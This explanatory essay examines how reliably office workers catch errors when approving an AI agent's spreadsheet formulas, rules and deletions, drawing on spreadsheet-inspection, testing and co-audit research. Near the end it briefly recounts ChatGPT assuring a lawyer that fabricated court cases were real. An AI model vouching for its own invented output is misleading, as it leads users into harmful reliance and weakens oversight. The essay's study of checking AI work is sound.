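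A current agent's error rate is plausibly well below 2% for a simple sum with a clear request, and above 2% for a long financial model. The sales manager's workbook is probably closer to the simple sum, but her requests leave out many details.

### How an approver differs from a checker in an experiment

The 56% figure comes from students who, like an approver, were checking other people's spreadsheets, so the fact that an approver doesn't share the author's blind spot is no reason to set d higher.

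But she may not know the plan behind the formula, and that would lower d. Software inspections usually begin with a meeting where the author explains the requirements and how the program works. *Thinking is Bad* calls this understanding critical for finding omissions and failures to meet requirements. The sales manager knows what she asked for but may never have worked out the details. An agent's summary can replace the meeting only if it mentions the decision the agent got wrong.

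Lack of time probably lowers d more than anything else. At the usual pace, software inspectors spend 18 to 36 seconds on each line, whereas the people in Yan's study of permission prompts spent about eight seconds on each decision. Those prompts were easier to read than a formula, but a busy office worker may well spend the same few seconds on either. *Thinking is Bad* reports that software inspectors find fewer errors when they rush. None of these studies shows how many errors a person finds in eight seconds, so the 28% in the table is only a guess at the effect.

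Agents can test their own work, which should lower e. The agents in Vals AI's benchmark recalculated and checked their workbooks before submitting them. Some agents can also ask about gaps in a request. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. A question about due dates would have prevented the fault in the reminder rule.

Testing can also make the approver's job harder. If the agent's tests remove the errors that are easy to find, the approver sees only the ones they missed. There are fewer errors, but she can be expected to notice a smaller share of them. People also correct obvious slips before showing a spreadsheet to a colleague, so the older detection rates already include some of this effect.

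Explanations could raise d, but they gave people only limited help in Ning and colleagues' study of database queries.

AI may also make different kinds of errors from people. *SpreadsheetBench 2* used an AI tool to sort Claude Opus 4.6's failures by cause. The most common causes were that the agent looked at too little of the workbook or chose the wrong cells to change. GPT for Work found the same weakness in its own agent. In two of the three cases that its agent failed every time, the information it needed was already in the sheet. The error in the sales manager's commission formula is of this kind, since the agent could have found the last row of sales by looking.

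In one *SpreadsheetBench 2* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a banking model. It used textbook definitions, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares to get book value per share, instead of following the workbook's existing conventions. Its references didn't match the row layout, and it got only 4% of the target cells right. An approver who read a summary of this work would have seen a correct definition and had little reason to object.

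If agents make fewer typing slips and more errors of this kind, d should fall. With 100 formulas and a 2% error rate, using the 48% that Aurigemma and Panko's students achieved on planning errors would raise the chance that at least one error survives only from 59% to 65%. Omissions matter more. If they made up half of the errors and nobody noticed any of them, a checker who found 56% of the rest would catch only 28% of all errors.

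The manager's knowledge of the business, by contrast, should raise d for planning errors. She remembers roughly what commission she paid last month, for example. Her knowledge helps only if the approval shows her the relevant decision and she applies what she knows, which the marketing professionals Virk and Liu studied often failed to do.

For an ordinary approval, 56% is more likely to be too high than too low. It could be too low for someone who knows the data well and opens the workbook.

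### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In the model, e and d are separate, but a lower error rate may reduce the detection rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find.

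Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer, which suggests that many of the misses were slips in responding. Wolfe's group replied that the effect persisted in more difficult searches. It also appears in radiologists' work. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms mixed into their normal workload, where cancer is rare, but 12% when half of the images showed cancer.

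Reading a formula is a different task from scanning a picture, and the older spreadsheet experiments can't show whether the effect carries over, because their spreadsheets usually contained many errors, often planted by the researchers. The closest evidence is from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed far fewer hidden defects just after the agent had done a task correctly, but that comparison involved very few people. Panko also cites estimates from human reliability research that people's normal error rates double under very low stress. Those estimates are for doing a task rather than checking one, though they fit the idea that undemanding work makes people careless.

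The effect probably applies to approvals, so we can't assume that people will detect 56% of errors when an agent is wrong once in 500 formulas. But it doesn't make a more accurate agent worse overall. In Wolfe's experiment, people viewing 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 tools at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower one.

The same holds in the table. If the agent's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2% and the manager's detection rate halved as a result, the risk for 100 formulas would be 13%, which is worse than the 8% she would have if she stayed alert but much better than the 59% she started with.

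### Whether a weak check on a better author is enough

One could still argue that a quick approval is good enough, because what matters to the office is how many errors remain, and a careless check of very accurate work can leave fewer than a careful check of mediocre work. If an office worker gets 2% of formulas wrong and a colleague finds 56% of the errors, 0.88% of the formulas are still wrong. An agent with an error rate below 0.88% would do better even if the person approving its work found no errors.

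The agent compares even more favourably with actual office practice. Few spreadsheets get a thorough check from a colleague, and authors are poor at checking their own work. To do better than an author whose work nobody checks, the agent only has to make errors in fewer than about 2% of its formulas.

Agents may already have reached that level on everyday tasks. 新浪网's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (2026) reports that the WPS agent scored 73.46% on all 912 original SpreadsheetBench tasks, which put it above human experts for the first time. If so, the experts failed more than a quarter of the tasks. These scores can't show who makes fewer errors per formula, but they are a good reason not to compare agents with a perfect human author.

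False alarms strengthen the argument. If the agent's error rate is 2%, an approver who finds 56% of the errors removes about 11 errors per 1,000 formulas. She does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than about one correct formula in 90. If the error rate is 0.2%, she removes only about one error per 1,000 formulas, and the limit drops to about one correct formula in 900. Some of He and colleagues' participants spoiled correct plans by editing them. An inexpert approver of a very accurate agent could easily do more harm than good if she rewrites formulas instead of asking about them.

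However, the argument assumes that people will ask an agent for the same amount of work they would have done themselves. If an agent is ten times as accurate but builds workbooks with 1,000 formulas instead of 100, the chance that at least one error gets past a check that catches 56% of errors is again about 59%. An office that once had a single commission sheet may soon have one for every region and product, each with its own approval.

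Counting errors also gives each one the same weight. In the sales workbook, the duplicate deletion does far more damage than the wrong range. An agent could make far fewer errors than the manager would and still do her more harm, if most of its errors were like the deletion.

A quick approval is therefore easiest to justify for a short formula with a clear request, in a workbook that the manager will look at again. It is hard to justify for the reminder rule, which acts on new balances without her, and hardest for the deletion, because the evidence may be gone by the time she doubts the result.

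## Which safeguards help people catch more errors

The reminder rule and the duplicate deletion need more than a quick approval. Researchers have tried several ways to catch more errors than one person does by reading alone: adding readers, testing with examples, displaying explanations of formulas, and using software to flag suspicious cells. The evidence is strongest for adding readers.

### Several people reading separately

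In Panko's 1999 experiment, sixty students working alone found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. They then met in 20 groups of three to check it again, and the groups found 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. The gain came entirely from combining what members had found separately, and Panko questioned whether the groups needed to meet.

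A calculation by Bishop and McDaid supports him. Their 34 students worked alone and corrected 58% of the errors. The researchers then combined the students' individual results into every possible group of three and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected. The average was 81%.

Three readers still find fewer errors than they would if their misses were independent. In that case, if each found a share d of the errors, together they should find 1 − (1 − d)³. The table compares this with the results, including those of a software experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono described in Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007).

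| Experiment | One person | Three people, if misses were independent | Three people, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid (trios on paper) | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono (software) | 23% | 54% | 44% |

The actual figures are lower because people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, and each reader has a 95% chance of finding an easy error and a 31% chance of finding a hard one, for an average of 63%. Three readers together would find nearly all the easy errors and 67% of the hard ones, or about 84% overall, which is close to Panko's result. This pattern also fits his finding that groups helped most with the errors that individuals found hardest.

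In the simple model of approval, with 100 formulas and 2% of them wrong, raising the detection rate from 63% to 83% cuts the chance that at least one error survives from 52% to 29%. Pooling readers' findings also combines their false alarms, so someone has to decide which objections are right.

Professional inspection takes a lot of time. Aurigemma and Panko give an average of 50 hours per person, based on Panko's own commercial work, which comes to 150 to 250 hours per spreadsheet for a team of three to five. They also cite 25 to 75 hours for a moderately sized spreadsheet at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam. Two colleagues would each need only 15 to 30 minutes to read 50 formulas at the usual pace of software inspection.

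People approving AI-proposed changes shouldn't rush. In one set of software inspections that Panko cites, teams found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. At 450 lines an hour, each line gets eight seconds, about as long as people in Yan's study spent on each permission prompt. These are records of ordinary inspections, so teams may have gone faster through simpler code that had fewer errors. Still, a rushed approver could plausibly find less than half the errors that a careful one would.

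### The need for a known answer

Instead of reading formulas, people can test a spreadsheet by entering numbers and checking the result, but it is hard to know what the right result is. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. For a complicated spreadsheet, the only way to get the answer may be to build another spreadsheet, which can have errors of its own. Panko adds that people tend to choose inputs that will confirm their work, and that professional testers need weeks of training to choose better ones.

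He therefore recommends inspection for most spreadsheets and testing mainly after a change. Testers can then check the new results against the old version, because results that the change shouldn't affect ought to stay the same. He bases this judgement largely on software practice and offers no experiment comparing the two methods on spreadsheets.

He may be too pessimistic, because a tester doesn't always need the complete answer. The sales manager can't add up 511 sales in her head, but she knows that one more sale of $1,000 should raise a 5% commission by $50. Checking how a result changes when an input changes is called metamorphic testing.

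### What You See Is What You Test

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues built a testing aid called What You See Is What You Test into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet. The user judges whether each value looks right, and the tool keeps track of what she has tested.

*Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes how the WYSIWYT method works. Every formula cell starts with a red border. When the user believes a value is right, she ticks a box in its cell, and the borders of that cell and the cells that fed into it turn blue. If a formula contains an `IF`, the tick counts only for the branch that produced the value, and the border stays purple until she tries inputs that use the other branch. If she later edits a formula, the affected cells lose some of their blue and need testing again.

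The colours show how many of the connections between cells she has tested. A connection is a place where one formula uses another cell's value. The researchers chose this measure because many spreadsheet errors are wrong references. The measure can't cover a connection that should exist but doesn't. If the manager ticked $23,950 because it looked like a plausible commission, the cell would turn blue, even though the last 32 sales aren't connected to it.

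Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the team's studies, dates the first controlled experiment to autumn 1999. People who used the method tested significantly more effectively and efficiently, even without training in the theory behind it, and were less overconfident. Fisher and colleagues report that the method has also helped people detect faults, though testing more thoroughly doesn't necessarily mean removing more errors.

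The team later added value checks, in which the user states the range a cell should stay within. Suppose a user allows 0 to 8 hours for each weekday and 0 to 40 for the week. If the weekly formula counts Tuesday twice, the software calculates a possible range of 0 to 48 and circles the conflict in red, even if the user doesn't know the correct total for any particular week.

Burnett, Cook and Pendse tested value checks in a controlled experiment with 59 end users. Those who had the checks were significantly better at fixing errors. Both groups had the coloured borders, so the difference came from the checks. Computer scientists had written the checks in advance, so the experiment did not show whether people would write any themselves. A check can also be too loose to help. If it allowed a total commission of $20,000 to $30,000, both the wrong figure and the right one would pass.

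### Drawing people into checking

Thorne and Ball's objection to all such tools is that overconfident people may see no need to test. Wilson, Burnett and colleagues tried to address this problem in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* with a method they call "surprise, explain, reward".

The surprise is a deliberately poor guess. When the user presses a button for help with testing, the software tries out values and displays their range as a suggested check, such as −1 to 0 hours for Monday. A user who knows that nobody works −1 hours may wonder what the suggestion means. If she points at it, she can read a short explanation of how correcting the range protects against bad values. As a quick reward for correcting it, the software circles any value outside the new range and stops trying impossible ones.

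Sixteen business students looked for errors in two spreadsheets with this method. The researchers showed them the help button but never mentioned value checks, yet 15 of the 16 entered some. The students wrote 279 checks, and 95% matched ones the researchers had devised earlier. On average, they entered their first check about 13 minutes into the first task, but less than four minutes into the second. Of the 93 red circles that appeared, 48 pointed to an error that the student then fixed.

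The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more errors people fixed because of the method. The students also knew their job was to find errors, whereas an office worker approving an agent's formula may not be looking for them. The study is still good evidence that people will use an unfamiliar checking feature if it catches their attention and soon proves useful, which is more than a general warning usually achieves.

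In a later controlled experiment, Oregon State University researchers found several reasons to prefer notices that people could look at when they were ready, and no reason to force an immediate response. An agent could therefore mark the commission cell with "32 rows of sales are not in this total" without interrupting the user. It still makes sense for the agent to stop and wait for a response before deleting anything.

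### Displays for AI-written formulas

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes the name "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check what an AI produces. It lists ten design principles, such as directing attention to the most likely errors, linking parts of the output to parts of the request, and involving a second person. The principles came from a one-day workshop and later discussions, so they are informed judgement rather than experimental results. The main examples are two spreadsheet tools.

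One safeguard restates a formula in words that the user can edit. *What It Wants Me to Say* (2023) introduced the technique. Gordon and colleagues describe a user who asks for average monthly sales. The AI writes code, and the tool translates it into "Create column monthly_sales_avg" and "Column sales divided by 12". If that isn't what the user meant, she edits the words and the AI writes new code.

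The restatement should be based on the code, because a summary of the commission formula based on the manager's request would be "commission on all sales", which hides the error. A restatement based on the formula would be "add rows 2 to 480 of column F and multiply by J1". But a restatement can only describe what the formula contains. The business users that Virk and Liu studied read accurate explanations and still overlooked most of what was missing.

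The other tool, ColDeco, shows how a formula treats the data. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a formula that builds people's initials from three columns of names. ColDeco can split the calculation into helper columns, one for each intermediate result. It also groups rows that the formula handles in the same way and shows one row from each group. In this example, one group has normal initials, and the other has a blank because those people have no middle name. A user who checks only the first few rows could easily miss the rows with blanks.

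Twenty-four spreadsheet users each judged four AI-written columns, with up to seven minutes per column. Two columns were correct and two had errors in a few rows. The helper columns were unavailable half the time.

| AI-written column | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Faulty | 20 of 48 | 28 of 48 |

The faulty columns were also the more complicated ones, and people ran out of time on 16 of the 48 attempts. Of the 32 judgements they finished, only 63% were right, when guessing would give 50%. Helper columns made no significant difference. On one faulty task, two of the 12 people with them judged it correctly, compared with seven of the 12 without them.

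People nevertheless rated the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that people liked plan mode, although their workbooks were much the same with or without it. Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and the number of clicks needed to reach the relevant column, and they may be right. But their study had no group without any of ColDeco's features, and 18 of the 24 participants had at least moderate programming experience, so it offers little reason to expect large gains in an ordinary office.

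The grouped rows can also omit useful information, because ColDeco displays only the columns that a calculation uses. A similar display for the reminder rule would leave out the due dates, because the rule doesn't use them, and the manager would lose her best clue.

More recent displays have had mixed results. Pista's step-by-step explanations barely improved the finished work. Hossain and colleagues' display showed the user's own restriction next to the combined effect of the agent's steps, and it more than halved approvals of forbidden actions. A similar display may help people check formulas better than a fuller explanation of the formula alone.

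### Software and AI as a second reader

A checker that finds some errors can make its user stop looking for the rest. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021) tested this with a machine-learning tool trained on spreadsheets with known faults to highlight suspicious formulas. The tool works differently from older error-flagging software, but the user's job is the same.

Fifty-nine people received a project budget from the energy company Enron that contained nine faulty formulas. A fault-finding tool highlighted four of them and, by design, missed the other five. One group didn't have the tool, and a second group did. A third group had the tool but also had to tick a box acknowledging that it finds only some faults, and saw a reminder when they tried to finish.

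| Average per person | Faults found, out of 9 | Correct formulas marked as faulty | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5.60 | 2.40 | 11.3 |
| Tool | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| Tool and reminders | 6.26 | 3.15 | 10.9 |

People with the tool alone found significantly fewer faults than people with no help. Nearly everyone in the tool-only group found exactly the four highlighted faults and then stopped. The reminders removed this effect, but the improvement over having no tool was not statistically significant. Both tool groups had already read in the manual that the tool might miss some faults, so a reminder at the moment of finishing was evidently more effective than the manual's warning.

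The experiment shows how a partial check can do harm. A second AI that reports two problems in a workbook, or none, could easily have the same effect on an approver. However, the experiment isn't a fair test of the tool's usefulness, because the researchers chose a case in which it missed more than half the faults and raised no false alarms.

Whether a second AI misses the same errors as the first depends on the task. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, pooling the errors each AI system found helped, as it did with Panko's students. Together, the systems caught far more errors than the best one alone, but they all missed the same few omissions. The systems that Ning and colleagues studied also tended to fail on the same database questions, so agreement between two models can be falsely reassuring.

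Asking a model to confirm its own work is an even weaker safeguard. Gordon and colleagues mention a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It replied that they were, he filed them, and a judge fined him. Current models are far more accurate than that one, but a model that has misread a request may well misread it again when it checks the result.

It therefore makes sense to treat a second AI's objections as useful leads and its approval as weak evidence. The second AI will probably do better if it works from the manager's original request and the sales records rather than the first agent's summary, which may repeat the mistake. Even then, if her request never mentioned due dates, the second AI has to identify the omission unprompted, just as she does. She should read the work herself before she reads the AI's objections. These suggestions follow from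 the evidence, but none of the experiments above tested them.

### Checks for the sales workbook

Three kinds of check would expose all the faults in the manager's workbook without requiring her to read a formula closely:

| Proposal | Check | What she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Commission formula | Compare the number of rows in the formula with the number of sales | 479 rows against 511 |
| Commission formula | Work out the commission on three sales by hand and test each on a copy | Changing the last sale has no effect on the total |
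| Reminder rule | List the e-mails it would send, without sending them | A customer who received an invoice yesterday |
| Duplicate deletion | Count the rows and the different invoice numbers before and after | Both fall from 511 to 371 |

The row count takes seconds. In Excel, `=ROWS(F2:F480)` gives 479 and `=COUNT(F:F)` gives 511, if column F holds only sales and a heading. The count can't detect a wrong commission rate or list prices used instead of the contract's discounted ones.

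Checking a few sales by hand can catch the error if she works from the contract rather than the workbook. For a $1,000 sale at 5%, she expects a $50 commission, so she sets that sale to zero in a copy of the workbook and checks that the total commission falls by $50. She should choose the sales deliberately, because three picked at random would have only about an 18% chance of including one of the 32 omitted rows. Checking the first row, one from the middle and the last row is certain to expose a range that stops early.

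A dry run of the reminder rule should list each customer's balance and due date, even though the rule ignores the due date. She should simulate a month, because a single day would reveal the premature reminder but not that the same customer gets another one every morning. Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Zhao and colleagues found that displays of what rules would do helped people choose between long sets of rules. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, people rarely opened such information, so the agent should produce the list without being asked.

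Counting the different invoices is a better check on the deletion than counting the rows. If the agent had removed only repeated entries, that count would have stayed at 511. A fall to 371 means that 140 real sales are gone. She should run this check on a copy, or at least have the agent move the rows to another sheet before it deletes anything.

The case for these checks rests mostly on reasoning and on past failures that similar comparisons would have exposed, such as Public Health England's missing COVID-19 cases. None of the studies above measured how many errors office workers catch with them. The checks take little effort, though, and avoid the main weakness of reading, because each compares the agent's work with something the agent didn't write.

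### Expert review for consequential changes

An office can't give every formula a professional inspection. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, an inspection of 150 to 250 hours would cost $7,500 to $12,500, more than either the $1,600 error in the commission formula or the $7,000 error from the deletion. That inspection would have been well worth the cost for JPMorgan's risk model.

Gordon and colleagues suggest checking more carefully where an error would do more harm. A mistake in an exploratory calculation may not matter, but the same mistake in a figure behind a major decision could be disastrous. According to Aurigemma and Panko, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers follows a rule of this kind. After opponents in legal disputes found errors in its planning models, the Corps began requiring a team of subject experts and software or spreadsheet specialists to review new models, which takes a few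 hundred hours.

Panko would go further and have companies thoroughly check every important spreadsheet and devote 25% to 40% of development time to checking. He warns against checking only the riskiest formulas. That is a sound reason to check every cell in an important workbook, but a weaker argument against choosing which workbooks and actions get a full check.

None of these sources compared matching the depth of review to the consequences with checking everything lightly, so the choice is still a matter of judgement. People may also misjudge the consequences. A standing e-mail rule, for example, takes one click to approve and looks minor beside a large financial model. It would be sensible to ask how much money is involved, whether anyone could undo the action, whether it will repeat without another approval, and whether it affects people outside the office. By those tests, the manager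 can approve the commission formula after counting the rows and checking a few sales by hand, but she should ask a colleague who knows the customers to go through the reminder list and the rows marked for deletion before either goes ahead.
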